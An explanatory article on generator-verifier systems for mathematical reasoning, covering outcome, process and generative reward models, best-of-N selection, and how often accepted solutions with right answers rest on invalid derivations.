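# Generator-Verifier Systems and Whether Selection by a Verifier Ties Answers to Sound Reasoning

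## What a generator-verifier system is, and what it would mean for its answers to rest on sound reasoning

A generator-verifier system solves a problem by proposing several solutions and choosing among them. A language model, the generator, writes the candidate solutions. A verifier (which may be a second language model or an ordinary program) scores them, or accepts some and rejects the rest. The generator picks each piece of text at random from a probability distribution, so if it is given the same problem a hundred times, it writes a hundred different attempts, some better than others. Most of the research concerns mathematics, where a candidate consists of a derivation (the written steps) and a final answer.

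Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, set the pattern that later systems follow. They built GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps each, and trained a generator and a separate verifier from OpenAI's GPT-3 models. For each test problem the generator wrote 100 solutions, the verifier estimated the probability that each was correct, and the system returned the solution with the highest estimate. Accuracy rose about as much as it would have with a generator thirty times larger. The usual name for this procedure is best-of-N: sample N candidates and keep the one the verifier scores highest. (In *V-STaR* (2024), a later method for training verifiers, it appears as best-of-k.)

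So the method yields more right answers. Whether those answers come with sound reasoning, and because of it, is harder to establish.

### One fraction, four candidates

Suppose the problem is to simplify 16/64, and the generator writes four candidates. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Candidate | Derivation | Answer | Verifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Divides 16 and 64 by 16 | 1/4 | 0.94 |
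| B | Strikes out the 6 in 16 and the 6 in 64 | 1/4 | 0.91 |
| C | Halves top and bottom to get 8/32, 4/16 and 2/8, then halves only the top | 1/8 | 0.22 |
| D | Subtracts 15 from top and bottom | 1/49 | 0.03 |

Best-of-N returns A, as it should. But if the generator had happened not to write A, the system would have returned B, and a verifier that accepts everything scored above 0.5 would have accepted both.

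B reaches the right answer by an invalid method. Striking out the sixes in 26/64 gives 2/4, but the true value is 13/32. Apart from cases where the cancelled digits are final zeros, the method works for only three other fractions below one with a two-digit numerator and denominator: 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a set of test items for verifiers in mathematics, science and engineering, uses 16/64 as an example of a "lucky guess". In that example, a verifier that checks only the outcome passes the solution, while one that also checks the process rejects it.

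B is a flawed-correct solution, meaning that its final answer is right but its derivation has a substantive error or gap. Some cases are less clear. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a model's solution to a problem that asks how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly gets six masks a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplies by two to get the right answer, 12. A charitable reader would simply correct that sentence, whereas the cancelled sixes can't be corrected without replacing the method. Both solutions count as flawed-correct. Wang and colleagues' annotators found such solutions in about 17% of the responses they collected, but any figure like this depends on how strictly the markers treat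 cases like the face masks.

### Selection and training

A system can use the verifier's scores in two ways, and a weakness in the verifier does different damage in each.

Selection leaves the generator unchanged, and the verifier's scores only determine which of its solutions the system returns. Training uses the scores to change the generator, so it writes different solutions afterward. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind did both on GSM8K. For selection, they sampled 96 solutions to each test problem and used a learned verifier to choose among them. For training, they sampled 96 solutions to each training problem, kept the one with the highest score, and trained the generator further on the solutions they had kept, repeating the cycle over five rounds.

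Suppose a verifier scores cancelling digits slightly higher than dividing, perhaps because cancelling is shorter. If the verifier is used only for selection, it returns candidate B whenever the generator produces it, but the generator produces B no more often than before. If the verifier is used for training, the generator learns from the higher-scoring solutions, so it produces B more often with each round and could eventually write little else.

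### Correct, valid, and actually used

An answer check tests whether an accepted candidate's final answer is correct by comparing it with a known correct answer. The check does not use anything written before the final answer.

A candidate has a valid derivation if each step follows and the steps together establish the answer. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) require each step to be correct under the rules of its domain, and the steps to be consistent with one another and with the conclusion. The experts who labelled solutions for *PRIME* applied a similar rule, marking a solution valid overall only if its reasoning was sound and derived the answer.

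Causal dependence is a fact about how the answer came about. It holds if the generator's answer would change were its written reasoning changed or removed. Researchers usually call this faithfulness. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) pictures it as a choice of route: information can travel from the prompt through the written reasoning to the answer, or it can take a shortcut from the prompt straight to the answer, leaving the reasoning as decoration. *LIFT* (2025), a training method meant to strengthen the dependence, includes a way to measure it one step at a time. Let *q* be the question, *r* the derivation, *a* the answer, and *r*⁽ⁱ⁾ the derivation with step *i* altered. The dependence of the answer on step *i* is then

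$$\log p(a \mid q, r) - \log p(a \mid q, r^{(i)})$$

If altering a step cuts the probability of the answer 1/4 from 0.90 to 0.09, the difference in natural log probability is about 2.3. If the probability falls only to 0.88, the difference is about 0.02, which means the answer depended very little on that step.

A solution can have one of these properties without the others, although a good human solution has them all. The equation 16/64 = 1/4 appears many times in the training data of any model trained on schoolbooks, so the model may answer 1/4 regardless of what it has just written. If so, candidate B has only a correct answer, because its derivation is invalid and the answer did not come from it. Candidate C has only causal dependence, if its 1/8 really did come from forgetting to halve the bottom number.

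An example of validity on its own is harder to construct, because a valid derivation from the problem as stated cannot end in a false answer. A true answer can still fail the answer check, however, if the answer key is wrong (Cobbe and colleagues estimated that just under 2% of GSM8K problems contain errors serious enough to break them) or if the checking program does not recognise 0.25 as 1/4. If candidate A's faultless division were followed by a 1/4 that was recalled rather than calculated, and a misprinted key caused that answer to be marked wrong, the solution would have only validity.

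A derivation can also faithfully report invalid reasoning. If the generator really reached 1/4 by cancelling the sixes, candidate B is such a derivation. Someone auditing the model would want to see it, but it would mislead someone learning fractions.

Experiments show that at least some of these separations occur in real models. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct solutions by the model Gemma-2-9B, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. On GSM8K, only 3.9% of the continuations ended in a wrong answer. Most of the answers therefore did not depend on the corrupted step, although they may have depended on the intact steps before it. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, give a reason not to generalise from this result. Using artificial lookup puzzles, they took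 the internal activity of the model Qwen3-4B at the point where it stated a step and replaced it with activity from a run in which that step had come out differently. In about 77% of cases, the final answer changed to the one implied by the substituted step. Simple arithmetic gives a model many more ways to reach an answer without relying on its written steps than a chain of lookups through made-up names does.

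### Two precise questions

"Does acceptance tie an answer to sound reasoning?" is too loose to test. There are two ways to tighten it.

One question is how frequently the candidates that the verifier accepts have valid derivations, written P(valid | accepted). When acceptance means only passing the answer check, 1 − P(valid | accepted) is what Uesato and colleagues call the trace error rate, the share of solutions with correct answers that contain at least one wrong step.

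The other question is whether the verifier would reject a candidate it had accepted if the derivation were broken but the answer kept the same. With 16/64, the experimenter replaces the division by 16 with the cancelled sixes, leaves 1/4 in place, and checks whether the score drops. This resembles the test for causal dependence, in which the generator continues from the altered text and the experimenter observes its answer. The difference is that this test keeps the answer fixed and observes the verifier's verdict.

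A system can do well on either question and badly on the other. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. They trained small models only on valid derivations, using artificial word problems whose quantities and dependencies are all known, so that a program could check every step. On problems needing 15 operations, the longest in the training data, 4,027 of the 4,047 correct answers (99.5%) came with valid derivations. On problems needing 23 operations, 1,626 of the 2,376 correct answers (68%) did.

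If the answer check is the verifier, the answer to the behavioural question is no at both lengths, because the check ignores derivations and breaking one would never have changed a verdict. Yet the share of accepted candidates with valid derivations is high at one length and low at the other. The share fell because the generator had moved onto harder problems than it had trained on. A high share may therefore reflect only that the generator seldom makes mistakes that still lead to the right answer, which can stop being true as soon as the problems get harder.

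Conversely, a verifier might reliably mark down derivations with planted arithmetic errors and still accept many invalid ones, because the generator makes different kinds of mistakes. Of the 750 invalid derivations behind correct answers at 23 operations, 384 passed every check on syntax and arithmetic. They contained other errors, such as using the wrong quantity in a step, which can be detected only by comparing the derivation with the problem. A verifier that checked only arithmetic would have accepted all 384. The models were very small and the problems artificial, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but the logical point doesn't depend on model size.

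### Why the reasoning matters if the answer is right

Sometimes it doesn't matter whether the reasoning is sound. Uesato and colleagues concede that the rate of wrong answers is a fairly complete measure of performance when a user or a program can quickly confirm the final answer. Candidate B is good enough for someone who only wants the value of 16/64.

Unsound reasoning becomes a problem when readers cannot confirm the answer independently, which is usually why they asked. They can then check only the derivation, and checking it helps only if it supports the answer. A student who copies B's method will get the next fraction wrong. Nwadike and colleagues add that a software agent's later action may build on a faulty intermediate step and go wrong even though the final answer happened to be right. Uesato and colleagues reported wrong answers and wrong steps separately because wrong derivations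 are easy to filter out when they lead to wrong answers but much harder to catch when they lead to right ones.

### Two opposed expectations

There are good reasons to expect that selecting for better answers also selects for better reasoning. In mathematics, as Uesato and colleagues point out, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so discarding wrong answers also discards most of the bad derivations. It may also be easier for a learned verifier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer, in which case its score will track the steps even if it was trained only on outcome labels. Uesato and colleagues expect this to hold less well outside mathematics, in domains where bad behaviour can help earn a good rating.

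The contrary expectation is based on those labels. Some verifiers learn from judgements of individual steps, but Cobbe and colleagues labelled a training solution correct whenever its final answer matched, and they acknowledged that some of these solutions used flawed reasoning. Such labels train a verifier to score the cancelled sixes highly. Cobbe and colleagues also found that a small verifier worked remarkably well with a much larger generator, which made them suspect that the verifier often relied on coarse cues instead of checking thoroughly. If they were right, selection removes wrong answers but does little to remove solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning.

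The disagreement about 16/64 depends on the gap between the scores of candidates A and B, which should be wide if selection filters reasoning. Scores of 0.94 and 0.91 are about what one should expect if selection filters only answers.

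## How outcome, process and generative verifiers are trained and used to select

A verifier learns to predict whatever labels its builders attach to the training solutions, so whether it can score candidate B far below candidate A depends first on what the labels measure. The differences between kinds of label are easier to see in a slightly longer problem than 16/64.

A cyclist rides 12 km at 6 km/h and returns over the same road at 4 km/h. What is her average speed? Suppose the generator writes candidate E:

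1. The way out takes 12/6 = 2 hours.
2. The average speed is (6 + 4)/2 = 5 km/h.
3. The way back takes 12/4 = 3 hours, so she rides 24 km in 5 hours.
4. Her average speed is 24/5 = 4.8 km/h.

E is a flawed-correct solution. Its answer is right, but step 2 is wrong because she spends more time at the lower speed. The later steps don't use step 2, so the derivation would be valid without it, and a lenient marker might overlook the error.

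### Outcome reward models

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines an outcome reward model (ORM) as one that reads a problem and a solution and outputs the probability that the final answer is correct. To build an ORM, Cobbe and colleagues first trained a generator on the word problems, stopping after two passes because its solutions began to grow too similar after that. They then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 if not, and trained the verifier on them for a single pass.

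The verifier is itself a language model, with a small added output that produces a number after every token (a word or part of a word). The training target for this number is the same at every token of a solution. Since E ends in 4.8, the tokens in step 2 are labeled 1, like those in the sound steps around it.

Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, which measures how far the score *r* lies from the label *y*. The usual choice is cross-entropy:

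$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORM}} = -\big[\,y \log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\,\big]$$

If the label is 1, the cross-entropy loss is 0.05 for a score of 0.95 and 3.0 for a score of 0.05. Cobbe and colleagues used squared error and reported that cross-entropy made a negligible difference, which is unsurprising because the same score minimizes both losses. Suppose a share *p* of the training solutions that the verifier can't distinguish have right answers, and it gives them all a score *r*. Their average loss is −[*p* log *r* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *r*)], which is lowest when *r* = *p*. The score therefore estimates how often similar solutions end in the right answer, and the loss has no term for whether their reasoning is valid.

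Partway through a solution, the score estimates how often solutions that begin this way reach the correct answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) ranked finished solutions by the ORM's score at the last token. The earlier predictions still matter for training. Cobbe and colleagues found that a verifier trained to predict at every token learned more slowly than one that predicted only at the end, but finished ahead. They suggested that predicting throughout encourages the model to judge the reasoning instead of memorising final answers. On small training sets their verifiers gave no benefit, which they attributed to overfitting to the correct answers.

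### Process reward models with human labels

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, given the problem and the solution up to that point. Lightman and colleagues had people label steps in solutions that a GPT-4 model had written to competition problems. A step was negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, positive if it was sound and made progress, and neutral if it was acceptable but made no progress. The positive label therefore requires slightly more than validity, since a true but pointless step can miss it. The labelers knew the correct final answer but had no worked solution for comparison. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on a set of screening questions.

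For nearly all of the data, labellers stopped at the first negative step. For candidate E, a reader would mark step 1 positive and step 2 negative, and leave steps 3 and 4 unlabelled. Lightman and colleagues chose this rule because it keeps the labelling cost close to that of judging a whole solution and makes the comparison with outcome labels fairer, since the only extra information is the location of the first mistake.

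The resulting collection, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Only about 14% of the labelled samples ended in a correct solution, because Lightman and colleagues deliberately favoured solutions that their current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. They chose these because the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each.

The PRM predicts a label after the last token of each step, and training maximises the probability of the label that the reader chose. With two classes, this gives the cross-entropy loss again, summed over the labelled steps:

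$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRM}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{m}\big[\,y_t \log s_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-s_t)\,\big]$$

Here *s*ₜ is the score of step *t*, *y*ₜ is its label, and *m* is the position of the first mistake, or of the last step if there is no mistake. The score estimates the chance that a human reader would pass the step.

Lightman and colleagues remark that outcome and process supervision give the same information about a correct solution, which is that every step is correct. This holds only if "correct" refers to the whole solution and not just the final answer. In E, an answer check labels every step 1, but a reader rejects step 2.

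### Step labels without human readers

Human labels are expensive, so Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the reader with a second language model, the completer. They cut a solution off after step *t* and had the completer finish it *N* times. They then ran an answer check on each of the *N* endings. Their soft label is the share of continuations that reach the known answer *a*\*, and their hard label is 1 if at least one does:

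$$y_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*] \qquad\qquad y_t^{\text{hard}} = \mathbb{1}\big[\text{some } a_j = a^*\big]$$

Suppose the completer continues E eight times from the end of step 2. Six times it computes the total distance and time, without using the 5, and gets 4.8. Twice it stops and answers 5. Step 2 then has a soft label of 0.75 and a hard label of 1. With invented counts for the other steps as well, the labels on E are as follows.

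| Step of E | Answer label | Human label | Soft continuation label | Hard continuation label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Time out | 1 | Positive | 0.875 | 1 |
| 2. Average of the two speeds | 1 | Negative | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3. Time back and totals | 1 | None | 1 | 1 |
| 4. 24/5 = 4.8 | 1 | None | 1 | 1 |

The invalid step gets a high label because later steps recover from it. A continuation label measures the chance that the completer can still reach the right answer from a given step. Shao and colleagues explicitly define a step's quality as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes training on such labels as essentially training a value model, the reinforcement learning term for a model that predicts future reward. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) makes the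 same distinction between the value of continuing from a step and the correctness of the step judged on its own.

Sometimes no recovery is necessary. Once candidate B has cancelled the sixes, it has already written 1/4, and every continuation only has to copy it. The cancelling step therefore gets the highest possible label under both formulas.

The labels can also err in the other direction, because a valid step looks bad if the completer is too weak to finish from it. Shao and colleagues labelled 160 steps by hand to check the automatic labels. With four continuations from a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels were right for 86% of the steps. More continuations made the hard labels worse, which they attributed to false positives. The arithmetic supports this explanation. If a completer recovers from a bad step one time in ten, the chance that at least one of *N* continuations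 succeeds and makes the hard label 1 is 1 − 0.9ᴺ, which is 34% for four continuations, 57% for eight and 97% for thirty-two. Soft labels don't have this problem and moved closer to the human labels as *N* grew. Shao and colleagues still trained their PRM on hard labels from eight continuations, because these were simpler to fit into ordinary language-model training and the resulting verifiers performed about as well. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* is stricter about lucky continuations, with a threshold of 0.1 for the value a trace can still reach, just above the 1/16 that a single success in 16 attempts would give.

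Larger completers produced better labels in Shao and colleagues' tests, and so did completers that had seen the same questions in training. This suggests that many of the labeling errors came from completers that failed to reach the correct answer from good steps. A much stronger completer would remove those errors but would also recover from more bad steps. If it recovered every time, every step would get the label 1, and the labels would contain no information about validity.

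Some methods that use less compute depend even more on the assumption that a solution can't recover from a bad step. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes one, OmegaPRM, which uses binary search to look for the first wrong step in a failed solution instead of sampling continuations at every step. This works only if continuations succeed before the first error and fail after it, so the search misses errors from which the completer often recovers.

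*SCAN* (2025) treats the mismatch as label noise that training should learn to tolerate. This suits random errors from sampling only eight continuations, but not mistakes that the continuations can correct, because those steps get high labels every time and more sampling won't help. For these mistakes, *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) has a language model read each step together with its continuation and mark the step incorrect if the continuation had to correct a flaw in it, even when the final answer is right. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), training on continuation labels gave the weakest results at locating errors, despite using the largest training set, while training on human labels gave the best results with the smallest set.

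Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, build recovery into the score itself. Their PRM estimates two probabilities for each step: a break probability *α*ₜ that the step spoils a derivation that was sound so far, and a repair probability *β*ₜ that it fixes or supersedes an earlier error. The score *g*ₜ is the probability that no error remains unresolved after step *t*:

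$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-g_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

If *g*₁ is 1 for candidate E and step 2 has a break probability of 0.9, the score falls to 0.1. If step 3 has a repair probability of 0.8 and no chance of breaking anything, the score rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. A low score at step 2 and a high one at the end can both be right because they describe the derivation at different points.

Gan and colleagues train the intermediate scores on a fifth of PRM800K. They train the final score on answer labels, after using a language model to remove cases where the answer and the reasoning disagree. PRM800K has almost no labels after a first mistake, so it contains almost no examples of a repair. The repair probabilities must therefore come almost entirely from the answer labels, and their accuracy is limited by how well the language model filters those labels.

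### Verifiers that write out a check

A generative verifier delivers its verdict as text. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained language models to answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and used the probability of the word "Yes" as the score. In the fuller version, the verifier first writes a check of the solution, and the verdict comes after it. Different samples give different checks, so they averaged over several. For a problem *x*, a solution *z* and written checks *v*₁ to *v*ₖ, the score is

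$$r(x,z) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, z, v_i)$$

*K* is normally 32. Training uses the standard language-model loss, the negative log probability of each next token, on the checks and verdicts. A weighted term applies the same loss to correct solutions, to train the model to solve problems as well as check them.

In one of the paper's examples, two streaming services normally cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both, and a solution charges $8 for the pair. An ordinary ORM gave this solution 0.999. The generative verifier calculated that the pair should cost $16, and its average score for the solution was 0.0015. The example was hand-picked, so it shows only that a written check can catch such an error. Another example, a wrong solution to an algebra problem, scored 0.438, so the 32 checks were far from unanimous.

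The question and the label still concern the answer, so the probability of "Yes" estimates the chance that the answer is right, as an ORM's score does. The difference is in how much work the model does before it outputs a verdict.

To train such a verifier, Zhang and colleagues had another model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, write thousands of checks. They found that keeping only the checks whose verdict matches the label still leaves many poor ones, because a guess is right half the time. Suppose 40% of the checks really establish whether the solution is correct, and the other 60% contain plausible text but end in a guess. The filter keeps all of the sound checks and half of the guesses, so 30 of every 70 surviving checks, or 43%, are guesses.

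A verifier can also reach the right verdict for a wrong reason without guessing. Candidate C's mistake is in its last step, but the verifier might write a check that rejects the first step instead, wrongly claiming that half of 64 is 30. That check also ends in "No", which matches the label, so the filter keeps it and the verifier trains on a false objection.

Zhang and colleagues showed the writing model a reference solution to make real errors easier to spot. They removed the reference before training the verifier, which would not have one in use. However, any model-written solution with the right final answer could serve as the reference, so the reference might itself be flawed-correct. The filter has a worse effect on candidates like B. If an answer check supplies the labels, B is labelled "Yes", so the filter discards any check of B that ends in "No", even one that explains exactly why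 cancelling the sixes is invalid. This removes the checks that would teach a verifier to reject flawed-correct solutions and keeps those that accept them.

### A check for every step, without known answers

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tried to avoid this dependence on correct answers. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems. Without access to the correct answers, a larger model checked every solution 16 times, giving a verdict on each step. The majority verdict on each step became its label. For each solution, they kept one of the 16 written checks whose verdicts matched the majority at every step. They used about 63,000 such checks to train verifiers, one of which explains its verdict on each step before giving it.

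They also trained verifiers on checks written with access to the correct answer, and these verifiers were slightly worse at finding errors. They attribute this to the answer anchoring the checker, which then passes flawed steps when the solution's final answer is right and rejects sound steps when it is wrong. For example, a checker that knows the cyclist's average speed is 4.8 may accept step 2 of E.

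Rahman and colleagues labelled 788 steps by hand without looking at the automatic labels. Their labels matched the majority vote of the 16 checks on 89% of steps, and a single check on 76%. If each check were right on 76% of steps and the checks erred independently, the majority would be right on about 98%. Mistakes in the hand labels may explain some of the shortfall. The rest must come from errors that the checks share, which is to be expected when one model writes all 16. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists correlated errors among the risks that grow as feedback depends less on independent evidence.

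*StepWiser* (2025) also trains a judge that reasons about every step before ruling on it, but takes its step labels from verified final answers. A judge trained this way still predicts how likely a step is to lead to a correct final answer, and writing out a check for each step doesn't by itself change that.

### From scores to a selection

An ORM or a generative verifier that gives one verdict per solution produces a single number, and best-of-*N* returns the candidate with the highest. A PRM produces one number per step, so a system that uses one needs a rule for combining the scores *s*₁ to *s*ₜ of a solution with *T* steps. The candidates are to have one score each:

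$$R_{\text{last}} = s_T \qquad R_{\min} = \min_t s_t \qquad R_{\text{prod}} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} s_t$$

The product of the step scores has the clearest meaning. Human labelers stop at the first mistake, so *s*ₜ is roughly the chance that step *t* is sound given that every earlier step was. The product is then the probability that every step is sound, which is how Lightman and colleagues define their solution score. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) also uses the product. However, the product is biased against long solutions. Ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82, and forty give 0.45. Shao and colleagues took the minimum, which depends only on the weakest step.

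Suppose a PRM trained on human labels scores candidate E and two others, F and G. Candidate F is a valid derivation in twelve short steps. Candidate G gets 6 km/h in two steps by assuming that the return trip also takes two hours. The scores are invented.

| Candidate | Answer | Step scores | Last step | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 4.8 | 0.97, 0.20, 0.90, 0.95 | **0.95** | 0.20 | 0.17 |
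| F | 4.8 | 0.90 at each of twelve steps | 0.90 | **0.90** | 0.28 |
| G | 6 | 0.55, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | **0.33** |

Each rule picks a different winner from the same scores. The last-step rule selects the flawed-correct solution, although the PRM detected its error. The minimum rule selects the valid one. The product rule selects a wrong answer because it multiplies F's score by 0.9 twelve times.

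The rules have different meanings for a PRM trained on continuation labels. If its scores for E matched the soft labels exactly, the last-step rule would give 1, the minimum 0.75 and the product 0.66. At the last step there is nothing left to continue, so the label is the result of the answer check, and the last-step rule turns the PRM into an ORM. The product no longer has a clear meaning, because each score already estimates the chance of reaching a correct final answer, and multiplying the scores counts that chance repeatedly.

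In Lightman and colleagues' tests, the choice between the product and the minimum made little difference. With 1,860 candidates per problem, selecting by the product solved 78.2% of the problems and selecting by the minimum solved 77.6%. But they graded the selected solutions by final answer, so choosing E would have counted as a success. The comparison therefore can't show which rule is better at excluding invalid derivations.

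A system can also pool candidates that agree. The score-weighted vote adds up the scores behind each answer and returns the answer with the largest total:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]\; R_i$$

With the product scores above, 4.8 gets 0.17 + 0.28 = 0.45 and beats 6, which gets 0.33. The vote selects the right answer even though a solution with the wrong one ranked highest, but part of the winning total comes from E, whose derivation is flawed. If the generator had written G twice, 6 would have won with 0.66. Cobbe and colleagues used a simpler version in which only the top-ranked solutions vote, with one vote each. With 100 candidates, letting the top three to five vote worked best.

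Voting selects an answer without selecting a particular derivation. To show its reasoning, the system must still choose among the candidates that gave the winning answer, and the vote totals don't show which of them are valid.

### What a verifier could learn about validity from each label

An answer check gives candidates A and B the same label, so the verifier can learn to score them differently only from other problems. For example, cancelling the sixes in 26/64 gives a wrong answer and the label 0, and a verifier trained on many fractions where the trick is used can learn that it usually fails. If the verifier can't work out 16/64 itself, what it learned about the trick will lower its score for B.

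This only helps while the verifier can't reliably predict whether the answer is right. An ORM that could simplify fractions perfectly would give A and B the same score, which would correctly predict their labels, because both reach the right answer, 1/4. As an ORM gets better at predicting correctness, the score gap needed to filter out unsound reasoning can therefore shrink.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a more optimistic case for answer labels. Its method has a verifier write out its reasoning about a solution and rewards it only for correctly predicting whether the answer is right. Verifiers that judge the steps accurately should predict better and so earn more reward. This argument holds only if the validity of the steps determines whether the answer is right, and if the verifier needs its written reasoning to make the prediction.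 Candidate E fails the first condition because its answer is right despite an invalid step. Candidate B fails both if the verifier already knows what 16/64 equals.

A label for a whole solution can also come from checking its steps. In one experiment, Lightman and colleagues had their large PRM label a solution correct only if every step passed, and smaller verifiers learned more from these labels than from answer checks. Labels of this kind differ for A and B, even though the verifier receives only one number per solution.

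Continuation labels add information about where a solution went wrong. In E the soft label dips from 0.875 to 0.75 at the bad step, and a verifier could learn to associate such dips with errors. But the label also dips at valid steps that leave a solution hard to finish, and it doesn't dip at the step where B cancels its sixes.

A verifier trained on the majority vote of written checks can learn to reject B if most of the checks reject it. Any error the checking model consistently misses will be labeled correct in the training data.

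Human step labels are the most direct, since a reader can mark step 2 of E as wrong regardless of the final answer. But most solutions in PRM800K end in wrong answers, so most of its bad steps come from those solutions. A verifier could fit nearly all the labels on those steps by learning which steps lead away from the right answer, and it would then accept the bad steps in E and B.

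## What probability theory says selection can guarantee

The harm from those bad steps depends on how often the generator writes solutions like B and E, and how often it writes valid ones. These frequencies and the verifier's acceptance rates determine the share of accepted solutions that are valid.

### From acceptance rates to valid solutions

Every candidate for a given problem is valid, flawed-correct or wrong. Let *v*, *f* and *w* be the shares of the generator's output in these groups, and let *a*ᵥ, *a*_f and *a*_w be the chances that the verifier accepts a solution from each. Bayes' rule then gives

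$$P(\text{valid}\mid\text{accepted}) = \frac{v\,a_v}{v\,a_v + f\,a_f + w\,a_w}$$

The numerator is the share of all samples that are valid and accepted, and the denominator is the share that are accepted, whether valid or not.

On an easy problem, 30% of the generator's solutions might be valid, 10% flawed-correct and 60% wrong. A perfect answer check would then accept 40 out of 100 samples, and 30 of those 40, or 75%, would be valid. A system that samples until the check accepts a solution will almost always get one within ten attempts, since the chance of ten wrong answers in a row is only 0.6%. But that solution has a 75% chance of being valid whether it came on the first attempt or the fiftieth.

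Suppose the answer check is replaced with a process verifier that accepts 90% of valid solutions, 50% of flawed-correct ones and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 100 samples, it accepts 27 valid, 5 flawed-correct and 3 wrong solutions, so 27 of the 35 accepted, or 77%, are valid. That is barely better than the answer check, but the process verifier doesn't require a known answer.

On a hard problem, the samples might be 5% valid, 10% flawed-correct and 85% wrong. The answer check accepts 15 samples in 100, of which 5 are valid. The process verifier, with the same acceptance rates as before, accepts 13.75 on average, of which 4.5 are valid. With either method, about 33% of the accepted samples are valid.

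| Share of solutions returned | Easy: right answer | Easy: valid | Hard: right answer | Hard: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 40% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Perfect answer check | 100% | 75% | 100% | 33% |
| Process verifier | 91% | 77% | 69% | 33% |

The process verifier raises final-answer accuracy on the hard problem from 15% to 69%, but two-thirds of the solutions it accepts are still invalid.

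Rearranging the formula shows exactly when a verifier does better than a perfect answer check:

$$f\,(a_v - a_f) > w\,a_w$$

The left side is the gain from accepting flawed-correct solutions less often than valid ones, and the right side is the loss from letting some wrong answers through. On the easy problem the gain is 0.04 and the loss is 0.03, so the process verifier does slightly better. On the hard problem the gain is still 0.04, but the loss is 0.0425 because there are more wrong answers to let through.

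If the verifier accepts valid and flawed-correct solutions at the same rate, the left side is zero, and the verifier cannot come out ahead however it treats wrong answers. To do so, it has to reject flawed-correct solutions more often than valid ones. If the process verifier accepted only 10% of flawed-correct solutions instead of 50%, the valid share would rise to 87% on the easy problem and 46% on the hard one.

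A verifier can't learn this directly from answer labels, because they mark every solution with a correct answer as correct, whether or not its reasoning is valid. A verifier that predicted these labels perfectly would accept the same solutions as the answer check, so its figures would also be 75% and 33%.

*a*ᵥ may also need to be many times larger than *a*_f. Among accepted solutions, the ratio of valid to flawed-correct is (*v*/*f*) × (*a*ᵥ/*a*_f). On the hard problem, the generator writes two flawed-correct solutions for every valid one, so *a*ᵥ must be 18 times *a*_f to get nine valid solutions for every flawed-correct one among those accepted. A verifier that accepts 90% of valid solutions could then accept at most 5% of flawed-correct ones.

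### Ranking many candidates

Best-of-N has no fixed threshold, so a larger N makes the selection more extreme as well as giving the generator more chances.

One way to measure how extreme it gets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the system's outputs and the generator's own. This is the average, over the system's outputs, of the log of how much more likely selection has made each one. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Let *u* be a solution's position in the verifier's ranking of everything the generator might write, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. A single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range, while the best of N has density *Nu*ᴺ⁻¹. The divergence is then

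$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\log\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\,du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) includes a proof that the divergence cannot exceed this value when the possible outputs are discrete, as texts are. The bound grows slowly, from 1.4 nats at N = 10 to 5.9 at N = 1,000, so it may seem to guarantee that selection keeps the system close to the generator's normal behaviour.

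The bound is a weak guarantee because it limits how far selection can move the distribution but not whether it moves toward valid solutions. A shift of 5.9 nats is more than enough to make a rare flaw typical of the output. Raising some type of solution from one in 1,000 to 63% of what the system returns requires only about 3.7 nats.

Suppose one sample in 1,000 is flawed yet outscores every valid solution. The chance that N samples include at least one of these is 1 − 0.999ᴺ. If they do, best-of-N returns a flawed solution. The last column below assumes the easy problem and a verifier that scores every valid solution above all the other flawed ones.

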